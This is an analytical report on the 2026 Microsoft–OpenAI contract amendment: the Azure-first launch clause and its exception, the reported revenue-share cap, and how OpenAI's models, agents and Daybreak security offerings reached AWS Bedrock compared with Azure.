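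A shortage of computers may be a more common source of trouble than a missing feature. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report to the US securities regulator, Microsoft warned that it cannot meet customers' needs on time when demand exceeds capacity, and that it may change how it allocates capacity. If Azure had the right chips for a new model but too few to serve customers at launch, OpenAI could say that Microsoft "cannot" support the product. Microsoft could reply that it has the capability and lacks only the capacity.

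The distinction matters because Microsoft controls how it divides its computers among OpenAI, its other Azure customers and its own products. If a shortage counts, Microsoft could put Azure's position as the first launch platform at risk by giving chips to its own services. Otherwise, OpenAI might have to hold back a finished model from AWS until Microsoft had enough capacity to run it.

### Exclusivity, first refusal and a head start

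Siegler described the clause as a right of first refusal "of sorts". Microsoft had held an actual right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity from January to October 2025. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again* called the removal of that right "a big change". The Azure-first clause also gives Microsoft the first opportunity, but it applies to launches rather than computing capacity.

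| | API exclusivity | Right of first refusal | Azure-first clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Selling and running the API | Supplying new computing capacity | Releasing OpenAI products |
| What competing clouds may do | Nothing with the API, apart from US national security customers after October 2025 | Supply what Microsoft does not | Sell any product, normally after Azure |
| If Microsoft turns the business down | The API still stays on Azure | OpenAI can go elsewhere, except for API work | Depends on how one reads the exception |
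| End date | AGI or 2030, as stated in October 2025; ended in April 2026 | Ended in October 2025 | None published |

When Microsoft exercised its right of first refusal, it won the order outright. Accepting a product under the Azure-first clause gives it only an earlier launch date, because AWS can sell the same product later. That is worth much less to Microsoft unless the head start is long.

Read literally, the exception is stricter for OpenAI in another respect. Under the right of first refusal, OpenAI could turn to other suppliers if Microsoft was either unable or unwilling to supply the capacity. With a literal "and", Microsoft's unwillingness would not be enough. The "or" reading is therefore closer to the right of first refusal that Siegler had in mind, although Siegler used the comparison to explain why "and" matters.

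Full exclusivity was simpler to enforce than either the head start or the exception. If AWS had begun selling access to OpenAI's API in 2025, anyone could have seen the breach in the Bedrock catalogue, as long as the product was plainly an API. To check the head start, Microsoft needs two launch dates and an agreed definition of a launch, and for the exception it also has to establish what Azure could do at the time.

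### Who decides, what a breach costs and when the promise ends

The companies have not disclosed who decides that Microsoft "cannot" support something. If the decision is Microsoft's, it could insist that Azure is capable and require OpenAI to launch there first, while OpenAI, if it decides, could declare Azure inadequate whenever another cloud offers better terms. In October 2025 they gave the decision about AGI to an independent panel, but they announced nothing similar for this exception. Engineers could settle many of these disagreements by testing the product, but probably not those about what counts as necessary.

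OpenAI and Microsoft have not published the remedy for a breach either. A court could award Microsoft damages, but Microsoft would first have to show what it lost. Suppose a model appears on AWS a week before it reaches Azure. Microsoft would need evidence that customers chose AWS because of that week and would otherwise have bought from Azure. The CMA's survey would not help Microsoft's case, because the customers' choice of cloud had not so far depended much on access to models.

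Microsoft would be in a stronger position if the contract fixed a payment for each early launch or let it obtain a court order to stop one. The order would have to come quickly, because nobody can restore the head start once a model is on both clouds. Without either remedy, Microsoft might have to rely on OpenAI's interest in keeping a large supplier and shareholder content.

The clause also has no published end date. The announcement's dates, 2032 for Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology and 2030 for OpenAI's revenue share payments, don't cover the order of launches. The promise might last as long as the licence or end sooner. The lack of a date is a change from API exclusivity, which Microsoft told investors in October 2025 would continue "until AGI or through 2030".

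The two companies ended API exclusivity by agreement six months after Microsoft gave investors that assurance, without AGI and more than three years before 2030. By SiliconANGLE's count, the April amendment was at least the third revision of their agreement since the start of 2025. Even if the contract contains a date for the Azure-first clause, that date may be a poor guide to how long the clause will last.

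### What the securities filings add

US-listed companies must disclose important information to investors, sometimes including the contracts themselves, as with Amazon's agreement to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft's filings have added little about the Azure-first clause.

Two days after the amendment, Microsoft published its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the quarter that ended on 31 March. In the business overview, Microsoft told investors that it had "extended" the OpenAI partnership in October 2025 and April 2026. The overview mentions Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the revenue share payments it would continue to receive and its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, but not the order of launches or the fact that its licence was no longer exclusive.

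The quarter ended before the amendment, but timing may not explain the wording, because Microsoft repeated the same paragraph word for word in its annual report in July, when it had had three months to revise it. In the same report, Microsoft described Azure's competitive advantages in AI and listed "the latest models" among its services, but did not mention that OpenAI's would arrive there first. This may mean that Microsoft did not consider the head start important enough to single out, though the evidence is weak because companies keep such passages short and often reuse them.

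Microsoft also warns in its annual report that a strategic partnership, such as the one with OpenAI, may end in "early termination or renegotiation" if the arrangement does not anticipate the parties' changing interests. This warning applies to the clause, but it also covers acquisitions and joint ventures and does not reveal any plan to reopen the April terms. Still, the previous two versions of the OpenAI agreement lasted nine months and six months.

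Microsoft also handled the April announcement differently from the October one in its reports to the regulator. Its *Form 8-K* (2025) included a copy of the October blog post about OpenAI alongside its quarterly results. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), dated 29 April, attached only the press release on its results. Microsoft may have thought the October agreement more important to shareholders because it came with OpenAI's restructuring and a large purchase of Azure services. Including the April post would have given investors no information about the contract beyond what was already on Microsoft's website.

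OpenAI may eventually disclose more than Microsoft has. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially submitted paperwork for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026. A confidential submission lets the regulator review a company's documents before investors see them, so it did not make the Microsoft contract public. OpenAI has to publish a prospectus before it can sell shares to the public. Investors would expect it to explain OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft, which is one of its largest suppliers and shareholders and also sells its models. OpenAI might attach the agreement itself, but it could ask to black out commercially sensitive parts, probably including the length of the head start.

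## What each company gave up and kept in the April terms

Microsoft got a launch promise in return for giving up API exclusivity. Under the same trade, it would also stop paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, capped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and left Microsoft's shareholding in place. Microsoft can therefore earn money from OpenAI's models even when another company sells them, which affects how much it needs customers to come to Azure first.

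### A free licence, but not an exclusive one

Under the licence, Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology in its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and sell OpenAI's models on Azure. The licence still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to other companies. Axios' *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon* (2026) reported that the licence covers OpenAI's models and products but not its research.

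Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. Until April, it paid OpenAI roughly 20 percent of revenue from Bing and the Azure OpenAI Service, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. Neither company has confirmed that percentage, but both announced that the payments would end.

On Microsoft's earnings call two days after the amendment, an analyst asked about the new terms, and Nadella began with the licence (Microsoft, 2026). He said Microsoft had "a frontier model, royalty free", until 2032, "and we fully plan to exploit it". Earlier in the call, he gave two examples of what Microsoft had already built on OpenAI's technology. Copilot could now search a company's documents and messages in several steps, and its research agent could adjust its reasoning to the complexity of a request. Hood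 told investors that Microsoft's free access to its partners' technology helped its profit margins.

Microsoft's licence lasts two years longer than OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Under the published terms, Microsoft can keep using and selling OpenAI's models in 2031 and 2032 while neither company pays the other a share of revenue.

### OpenAI's payments and the reported $38 billion cap

OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030 "at the same percentage". The companies did not publish the percentage, but Axios and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) both reported it as 20%. Under the October agreement, the payments would have ended once the expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI breaks off Microsoft exclusivity to free up path for Amazon, Google* (2026) reported that they no longer depend on any such milestone. OpenAI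 gave up a possible early end to the payments, but their total is now capped.

The companies did not disclose the limit on revenue sharing. The Information reported in May that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters said in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion* that it could not immediately verify the figure. As of mid-November, OpenAI had no public filing that might show the actual limit, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

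If the reported 20 percent revenue share and $38 billion cap are right, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion of covered revenue. It would reach the cap sooner if payments from before April count. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, an article by the technology critic Ed Zitron in Where's Your Ed At, cites leaked documents that put those payments at $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025. Counting just these payments would reduce the $190 billion to about $183 billion.

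OpenAI would have to average about $41 billion a year to earn $190 billion between the amendment and the end of 2030. It took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $22.8 billion a year at that rate, according to Rolfes (2026) in *An Eye on OpenAI*, a note from the research firm PitchBook. That is too slow to reach the cap by the end of 2030, but Rolfes expected fast growth and estimated that OpenAI would reach it around 2028, saving $70 billion to $97 billion by the end of 2030.

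The estimated saving depends on OpenAI's projections, under which it would otherwise have paid Microsoft $108 billion to $135 billion. At a 20 percent revenue share, those payments imply revenue of $540 billion to $675 billion. Other figures in the same note point to slower growth, with revenue of about $30 billion in 2026 and $62 billion in 2028. Even if 2027 matched 2028, revenue for the three years would total only $154 billion, and OpenAI would not reach the cap before 2029.

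Microsoft gets its full 20 percent if OpenAI's covered revenue stays below $190 billion. Above that, the cap lowers OpenAI's effective rate. On revenue of $540 billion, the $38 billion cap would equal 7 percent. OpenAI had wanted a lower rate for some time. During an earlier renegotiation, The Information reported that OpenAI had told some shareholders it expected to pay its commercial partners about 8 percent of revenue by the end of the decade, down from just under 20 percent.

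### Where $100 goes

Suppose a business spends $100 on access to an OpenAI model. The table shows how the companies would divide the money, before the cost of running the model, if the reported 20 percent applied in both directions. Amazon's cut of a sale through AWS is not public, so the $20 in the table is an assumption.

| The business buys from | Before 27 April 2026 | Since then, until OpenAI reaches the cap | After the cap |
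|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, through Azure | Microsoft $80, OpenAI $20 (unknown: whether OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of its $20) | Microsoft $100, OpenAI $0 | Microsoft $100, OpenAI $0 |
| OpenAI directly | OpenAI $80, Microsoft $20 plus an unknown hosting fee | OpenAI $80, Microsoft $20 plus a hosting fee if the model runs on Azure | OpenAI $100, Microsoft only a hosting fee, if any |
| AWS | No API sales allowed; agent services in dispute | Amazon $20 (assumed), OpenAI $64, Microsoft $16 if AWS sales count | Amazon $20 (assumed), OpenAI $80, Microsoft $0 |

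OpenAI can now buy hosting for its direct sales from other companies, and those hosting fees may matter more to Microsoft than its 20 percent share of the revenue. Rolfes estimated that OpenAI spent 67 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing. That average covers the whole business, including free ChatGPT users, so it probably overstates the cost of serving a paying API customer. But if hosting cost even half as much, Microsoft would take in more from hosting than from its revenue share, though it would also have to pay for the computers.

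Sales through AWS probably count towards the revenue share, but neither company has confirmed this since the amendment. Their February statement included revenue from other clouds in the share, and in April they announced that the payments would "continue", with no exception for other clouds. TokenFeed's *Microsoft and OpenAI break up, split the revenue 80/20* reported that Microsoft gets 20 percent of what OpenAI earns on AWS, but the article is anonymous and cites no source.

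If AWS sales count, it is also unclear whether OpenAI owes 20 percent of the customer's $100 or of the amount Amazon passes on. The table assumes the latter. In an April memo reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model will make all its products*, Dresser wrote that OpenAI reports its Microsoft revenue share "on a net basis". That describes OpenAI's accounts, and the contract may define revenue differently.

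OpenAI used to receive $20 when Azure sold $100 of its models and now receives nothing. On the table's assumptions, it needs about $31 of new sales through AWS to replace that $20. These sales have to be new because a customer who moves from OpenAI's own API to AWS brings OpenAI less revenue than before. In Stratechery, Thompson took OpenAI's willingness to give up its Azure revenue as a sign that it saw AWS as "a massive opportunity".

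### Why exclusivity had become costly

Spending commitments gave many AWS customers a reason to avoid OpenAI. A company that has promised AWS $10 million this year but is on course to spend only $8 million still owes AWS the other $2 million. If it buys AI models through AWS and the purchase counts towards its commitment, the first $2 million of them costs it nothing extra. Buying the same amount from Microsoft or OpenAI would add $2 million to its spending and probably require another contract and security review. Anthropic's Claude models were available through AWS, so the company might choose Claude even if it thought OpenAI's models were slightly better.

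Thompson had argued for some time that this gave Anthropic "a real competitive advantage". Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the new deal was essential for OpenAI to succeed with businesses. He expected AWS and Google Cloud customers to be more likely to consider OpenAI alongside Anthropic once their own cloud provider offered OpenAI's models.

Businesses had shifted towards Anthropic. Rolfes put its share of their spending on language models at 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026, against 27 percent for OpenAI. About 18 months earlier, OpenAI had 50 percent and Anthropic 24 percent. The 2026 figures are approximate because Rolfes interpolated them from data published by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Rolfes attributed the shift to the lead of Anthropic's Claude Code in AI tools for programmers, which businesses often adopt first. OpenAI might therefore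 have lost much of this share even if AWS had been selling its models all along.

Many startups on AWS bought from OpenAI directly, which Garman called "a very common pattern." This does not contradict the argument about large customers, because startups are less likely to have millions of dollars of committed spending to use up.

Muppidi and Holmes of The Information reported that, over three years in which Microsoft was the only cloud provider that could sell OpenAI's models, businesses bought more access to them from OpenAI than from Microsoft. This suggests that exclusivity brought Azure fewer customers than Microsoft might have hoped.

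Thompson argued that exclusivity was "actively damaging Microsoft's investment in OpenAI". When an AWS customer refused to use another cloud and chose Claude, Azure gained nothing and OpenAI lost a sale, which also hurt Microsoft as a large OpenAI shareholder. Given Anthropic's rapid growth, Thompson thought Microsoft had to protect its investment even if that made Azure less distinctive. He considered the shareholding the most important of the five published terms.

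The size of the stake supports him. Rolfes put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. At that valuation, Microsoft's stake would be worth about $170 billion even if new funding had diluted it from about 27 percent to 20 percent. That is more than four times the most Microsoft can collect under the reported cap. However, the stake's value is on paper and could fall, while the revenue share brings in cash.

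His argument depends on how many customers would have switched to Azure to get OpenAI's models. If most would have, exclusivity was worth keeping. The CMA's survey of cloud customers suggests that relatively few would have.

### What Azure lost

Pedchenko and Lapshin, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI reconsidered its relationship with partners* that investors saw the amendment as the loss of an important competitive advantage for Microsoft. Thompson agreed that Azure had benefited from being the only one of the largest cloud providers with OpenAI's models, but he thought Microsoft lost more through OpenAI than it gained through Azure.

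By April, Azure also had the advantage of being the only cloud provider that sold both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which it offered through Foundry. Nadella said on the earnings call that the number of customers using both companies' models had doubled in a quarter. Once OpenAI could sell through Bedrock, AWS could offer both too.

The $100 example leaves out part of this loss, because customers who come to Azure for a model may also buy other services. Nadella told investors that more than 15,000 customers used both Foundry and Fabric, Microsoft's platform for storing and analysing data, up 60 percent in a year. He did not say how many of them had come for OpenAI's models, or how many already used Azure.

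The stock market reacted mildly. Reuters reported that Microsoft's shares fell 1.3 percent at first but were up 0.3 percent by midday. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 2.3 percent, while Amazon's fell 0.7 percent even though Amazon was best placed to benefit. Investors may have expected the change. Pedchenko and Lapshin quoted analysts at the investment bank Evercore, who said it was no longer a surprise because Microsoft wanted to offer more companies' models and OpenAI wanted to sell more widely.

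Some of the effects favoured Microsoft. Analysts at Barclays told Reuters that Microsoft would not have to build all the data centres OpenAI needed, which would free money for Copilot and other cloud customers. OpenAI could already buy its other computing elsewhere, so the April terms mainly added the freedom to move the API too. Reuters also noted that ending exclusivity might help Microsoft with competition regulators in Britain, the United States and Europe.

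### What a head start adds

Without the Azure-first clause, Microsoft would still have its free licence, its revenue share, its stake in OpenAI and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services. When asked about the new terms on the earnings call, Nadella talked about the licence, OpenAI's importance as a cloud customer and the stake. Hood added the revenue share and called its predictability "a real positive for us". In their answers, neither mentioned that OpenAI's products would ship first on Azure.

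A short head start would probably bring in little money directly. If businesses spent $10 billion a year on OpenAI's models through AWS, and a one-week head start moved an entire week of that spending to Azure, Azure would gain $192 million in sales. On the table's assumptions, Microsoft would have received 16 percent of that anyway, so it would be about $160 million better off before the cost of running the models. By comparison, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion in revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026.

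Few customers would move to Azure for a week, so Microsoft would benefit mainly from those who came for a new model and stayed. But it might struggle to serve them. Hood said on the April call that demand for Azure exceeded supply and that she expected the shortage to last at least through 2026. A customer who came for a new OpenAI model might take capacity Microsoft could have sold to someone else.

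The clause may be useful to Microsoft mainly as protection against getting models late. OpenAI now earns nothing when Azure sells its models, so it has a reason to steer customers towards its own API or AWS. Microsoft has a licence to the models, but the companies have not published any deadline for OpenAI to deliver new models. Without the clause, OpenAI might be able to launch a model on AWS months before providing it to Azure. If the licence contains delivery dates, Microsoft needs the clause much less.

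Microsoft will need this protection more after OpenAI reaches the cap. Microsoft will then receive no revenue share from sales through AWS, but it can still keep all the revenue from sales through Azure. The cap may matter even earlier, because if OpenAI is certain to pay the full $38 billion by 2030, an extra sale through AWS brings Microsoft its $16 sooner but does not increase the total.

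## OpenAI on Amazon's cloud from April 2026 and the agent products built there

AWS began offering OpenAI's models on 28 April 2026, less than 24 hours after the amendment freed OpenAI to sell them there, according to GeekWire. At the launch event in San Francisco, Garman said customers already had their applications and data on AWS but had been forced to "go to other places" for OpenAI's models.

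The launch had three parts, all in limited preview:

- **OpenAI's models**, which customers could call directly through Bedrock. Under API exclusivity, AWS could not have sold this.
- **Codex**, OpenAI's coding agent, which more than 4 million people were using every week.
- **Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI**, the service that Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over in March.

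Press accounts differ on whether the preview included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the week before. The Decoder named GPT-5.4 as the available model, while SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as the newest in the lineup. AWS's notice that day, *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026), referred only to "the latest OpenAI models", and Amazon (2026) gave no version number in its longer announcement. But OpenAI (2026) wrote on the same day that it was launching models on Bedrock "including our best frontier model GPT‑5.5". GPT-5.5 was therefore probably part of the preview from the start, though AWS may have opened it to customers gradually.

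AWS made GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex generally available on 1 June, according to its announcement *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). Managed Agents stayed in preview. At first AWS ran the models only in the United States, with GPT-5.5 in one region and GPT-5.4 in two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*. A company that had to process its data in Europe could not yet use them on Bedrock.

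### How a company buys OpenAI's models on Bedrock

Suppose an insurer keeps its claims system on AWS and wants a GPT model to summarise each claim.

1. An administrator gives the claims software permission to call the model, using the AWS identity system that already controls which databases the software can read.
2. The software sends a claim to Bedrock, over a private connection if the insurer wants one. The model runs on AWS's computers and returns a summary.
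3. AWS records the call in the insurer's audit log.
4. AWS charges for the tokens, the small pieces of text that the model reads and writes, and adds the charge to the insurer's ordinary AWS bill.
5. If the insurer has a committed-spend contract with AWS, the charge counts towards it.

AWS charges the same list prices as OpenAI, but buying through Bedrock lets the insurer use up its commitment and avoid having to approve a new supplier. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* quoted an engineering manager at a large company whose contracts with customers name the suppliers allowed to process their data. If those contracts name AWS but not OpenAI, the company would have to change them to buy from OpenAI. Amazon has told customers that they can use OpenAI's models on Bedrock without sharing their data with OpenAI.

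Codex works in much the same way. A developer sets Bedrock as the model provider and signs in with AWS credentials. The developer's company pays for tokens, with "no seat licenses and no per-developer commitments", according to AWS in *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026). That suits a company with many developers who use Codex only occasionally.

AWS's controls cover access to the model better than they cover what a company does with the model's answers. Marek Porycki, a strategic adviser quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that the audit log records a call to the model but not who had the authority to make the resulting decision. If the insurer lets the model approve claims as well as summarise them, the insurer has to decide for itself who has that authority.

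In November OpenAI made ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large companies, easier to buy through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for other companies' software. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's "in less than 6 months". It gave no figures, and fast growth is easier from a base of zero. OpenAI was evidently counting from general availability in June, because the April preview had begun seven months earlier. If the Azure-first clause also counts only general availability, an early preview on AWS would not break it, but a promotional post is weak evidence of how the contract defines a launch.

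### What Managed Agents contains

AWS can launch something before Azure without OpenAI breaking its promise. Azure may still have been first under some reasonable definition of "first", the exception may apply, or the new service may not count as an OpenAI product. Microsoft may also have agreed privately to let AWS go first.

Managed Agents is the clearest example of a service that AWS offers and Azure does not. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, AWS and OpenAI developed it together. It combines OpenAI's models, the Codex harness and AgentCore. A harness is the software that lets a model work through a long task and use other programs. The table shows what each part would do in the earlier example of a shop's refund agent.

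| Part | Its job | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | Decides what to do next | Concludes that the parcel was late and proposes a refund |
| Codex harness | Guides the model through the task and coordinates its tools | Makes the five model calls in the right order |
| AgentCore | Supplies the computers the agent works on and connections to other software | Connects the agent to the order records and payment system |
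| Memory and skills | Keep information between sessions and store procedures | Hold the case overnight and contain the refund rules |
| Identity and permissions | Limit what each agent can see and do | Let the agent read the order but not approve a large refund |
| Logging | Records each action | Shows when the agent sent the payment instruction |

AWS states on the same page that "the agent runtime and model inference remain inside AWS", so all five calls run on Amazon's side.

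### Whether Managed Agents is exclusive to AWS

When Thompson asked whether other clouds would get a similar service, Altman replied, "we're doing this exclusively with Amazon". Thompson then asked whether it was exclusive only because it used Amazon's components, or whether OpenAI meant to keep managed agent services in general on AWS. Altman said that "spiritually" the companies wanted it to be a joint effort, Stratechery reported. This exchange took place three days before the amendment. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon has published a contract term that makes the service exclusive.

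In practice, the finished service is tied to AWS because it depends on AgentCore and AWS identities. But OpenAI advertised a session at DevDay, its developer conference, on building with the Codex harness through its Agents API, so a company can get OpenAI's model and harness without Amazon's part of the service.

Garman told Thompson in April that AWS was "focused on doing this with OpenAI right now" and left open whether it would do the same with other models. By 2 December, AWS customers could also build with Claude Managed Agents on Bedrock, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

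Azure had a comparable service in full production first. When Microsoft launched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on Azure, it made them generally available in Foundry Agent Service, its own managed service for building and running agents. Managed Agents was still in public preview on 1 December, by which time OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6. But Foundry Agent Service is Microsoft's product, and a customer who wants OpenAI's harness may not see it as a substitute. Altman told Thompson that he no longer thought of the harness and the model as "entirely separable things", and that when Codex did something impressive he could not always tell whether the harness or the model was responsible.

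The most likely explanation for the launch on AWS is that Managed Agents is not an OpenAI product under the clause. Amazon put its own name first, and Garman said customers with a problem would call AWS, which would bring in OpenAI if needed. Alternatively, the clause may count only general availability as shipping, in which case Managed Agents has not shipped anywhere yet.

The exception fits less well. Azure cannot offer Amazon's AgentCore, but Microsoft has its own agent infrastructure and could probably have combined it with OpenAI's harness. There is no public sign that OpenAI offered Microsoft the chance or that Microsoft turned it down.

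The companies may also have addressed Managed Agents separately in the amendment, because Microsoft had known about the plan since February. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that covers Microsoft, wrote that the amendment seemed to give Microsoft's "official blessing" to what was already happening with Amazon and Google.

### Frontier

OpenAI Frontier, the platform for managing a company's agents, is harder to exclude from the clause. In their February statement, Microsoft and OpenAI called it one of OpenAI's "first party products" and said it would continue to run on Azure. Azure was therefore first in the sense that Frontier ran there before AWS could sell it.

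VentureBeat reported that the February deal made AWS the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, so Microsoft does not seem to have the right to sell it. If the Azure-first clause entitles Microsoft to sell each OpenAI product before AWS does, the clause conflicts with that exclusivity. OpenAI can keep both promises if "on Azure" means that a product runs on Azure, whether or not Microsoft sells it.

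Frontier is therefore evidence for the hosting reading of the clause, although the announcement's next sentence, about serving customers on any cloud, suggests the sales reading. The companies could also have removed the conflict by changing Amazon's exclusive right or by leaving Frontier out of the clause, but they have announced neither.

Azure hosted Frontier first, and it is unclear whether AWS has started selling it. OpenAI's December post listed its models, Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and Managed Agents among the products AWS customers could already use, but not Frontier. Frontier may not yet have gone on sale through AWS, or OpenAI may just have left it out.

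### The government clouds

AWS and Microsoft both run separate clouds for US government bodies and for companies that must meet government security rules. The AWS version is GovCloud, and Microsoft's main one is Azure Government. Microsoft put GPT-5.2 into its clouds for classified work in January (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure*, 2026), and by late April it also offered GPT-5.1 in Azure Government. GPT-5.4 reached GovCloud in June. InfoQ reported that it was the first OpenAI model in a government cloud, but both Microsoft offerings came earlier.

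For newer models, AWS moved ahead of Azure Government:

- **GPT-5.4.** AWS (2026) made it generally available in one of its two GovCloud regions on 3 June. In mid-June the newest model on Microsoft's list for Azure Government was still GPT-5.1. If that list was up to date, AWS was ahead by at least 12 days.
- **GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna.** These are the mid-range and cheapest models of the GPT-5.6 family. They reached both GovCloud regions on 24 August, as AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Azure Government got them 16 days later, on 9 September, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). It also got Sol, the most capable of the three, which AWS had not included in its August launch.

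Whether AWS was first depends on what counts as the product. If it is the model itself, Azure had GPT-5.4 first, because OpenAI released it while API exclusivity was still in force and its API had to run on Azure. If each government version counts as a separate product, AWS shipped first both times.

Even the government launch dates are open to argument. On 25 June, 22 days after GPT-5.4 became generally available in GovCloud, AWS announced that OpenAI's GPT models there had received FedRAMP High approval (*OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). An agency that requires this security approval for cloud services could not have used GPT-5.4 on AWS before then.

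If government versions count separately, the launch of Terra and Luna would be a useful test of the exception. Microsoft clearly wanted the models, because it launched them in September. If it was not ready in August because Azure Government could not yet support them, the literal "and" reading would have kept Azure first because Microsoft was willing, and the catch-up reading would have required OpenAI to wait 16 days. Only the "or" reading would have let AWS go ahead. But the record does not show why AWS was first. Nobody has said that Azure Government lacked a necessary capability, and OpenAI and Microsoft may never have meant the clause to apply separately to each government cloud.

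### The Daybreak cybersecurity models

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved security teams access to models that could be dangerous if misused. OpenAI announced two levels of access on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Both were on Bedrock a day later, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), although AWS's *Daybreak Red* gives 12 August as that model's launch date.

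Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model OpenAI trained for security work. An approved team can use it to find weaknesses in its own software and check whether an attacker could exploit them. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, so that the model will help with legitimate requests it might otherwise refuse.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced either level on Azure. This is only weak evidence that Azure lacked them, because OpenAI restricts both to approved customers and Microsoft could have offered them without an announcement. OpenAI could also argue that Blue, despite its different safeguards, is the same product as GPT-5.6 Sol, which Microsoft sells on Azure.

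AWS's *OpenAI Daybreak Blue* listing on AWS Marketplace names OpenAI as the seller, so the argument that might explain Managed Agents, that the service is really Amazon's, does not work for Blue. The listing's full title includes "Amazon Bedrock Edition", which suggests that OpenAI treats Blue on AWS as distinct from ordinary access to Sol.

Microsoft may have had a reason to decline the Daybreak models. Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported that Microsoft put its own first cybersecurity model into a multi-agent security system the week the Daybreak models launched. If Azure could have run OpenAI's models and Microsoft refused them to protect its own, OpenAI would have been free to launch on AWS under the "or" reading, but not under the literal "and". However, many cloud companies sell rivals' products alongside their own, so Microsoft's model is not evidence enough that it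 refused OpenAI's, and the public record does not explain the AWS launch.

OpenAI has kept investing in Daybreak on AWS. At Amazon's annual cloud conference in December, it announced that eligible customers could use GPT-6 Cyber through Red, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna through Blue. It also offered up to $25 million in AWS credits to organisations in essential services, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). Each eligible customer can receive $50,000 to spend on Daybreak models on Bedrock, so the full amount would cover 500 customers. OpenAI is paying for the credits itself to bring customers to its models on AWS.

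### No public use of the exception

Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI do not appear to have publicly invoked the exception for any of these products. When the products launched on AWS, Amazon and OpenAI cited customer demand and the convenience of AWS's security and billing. They did not suggest that there was anything Azure had been unable to support.

OpenAI might not have to announce that it was using the exception, and could settle the matter privately with Microsoft. Microsoft could also waive the Azure-first requirement even when the exception did not apply. An outsider could not tell such a waiver from a use of the exception or a launch that the clause never covered.

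Microsoft also seems not to have complained publicly about the government or Daybreak launches. It had reportedly threatened to sue in March, so its silence suggests that it either accepted that the contract allowed these launches or did not think them worth a dispute.

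## How far ahead Azure was at each model launch, April to December 2026

Azure's head start over AWS has usually lasted days. GPT-5.6 reached all Azure customers four days before it reached all AWS customers. The gap for GPT-6 Astra was probably also four days, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it was about a day at most. AWS customers waited about five weeks longer than Azure customers for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released that model while API exclusivity still kept it off other clouds.

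The table covers OpenAI's main models since April. It leaves out Google Cloud, where OpenAI's models were in an invite-only preview in late October.

| Model | OpenAI's own release | Azure preview | Azure general availability | Bedrock | Azure's lead in general availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Week of 20 April | None known | Probably by 27 April | Preview 28 April, general availability 1 June | About 5 weeks |
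| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | None known | 9 July | 13 July | 4 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected organisations | 3 September | Probably 4 September | 8 September | Probably 4 days |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | By 22 September | None known | Probably 22 September | By 1 November | Unknown, at most about 40 days |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | By 1 November | Unknown | Unknown | By 1 November | Unknown |
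| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | None known | By 18 November | By 18 November | About a day at most, and AWS may have been first |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### How firm the dates are

Before the amendment, Microsoft announced that GPT-5.5 "will be generally available" in Foundry. If it became available there by 27 April, Azure customers could use it in production at least 35 days before AWS customers. That lead came from API exclusivity, not from the Azure-first clause.

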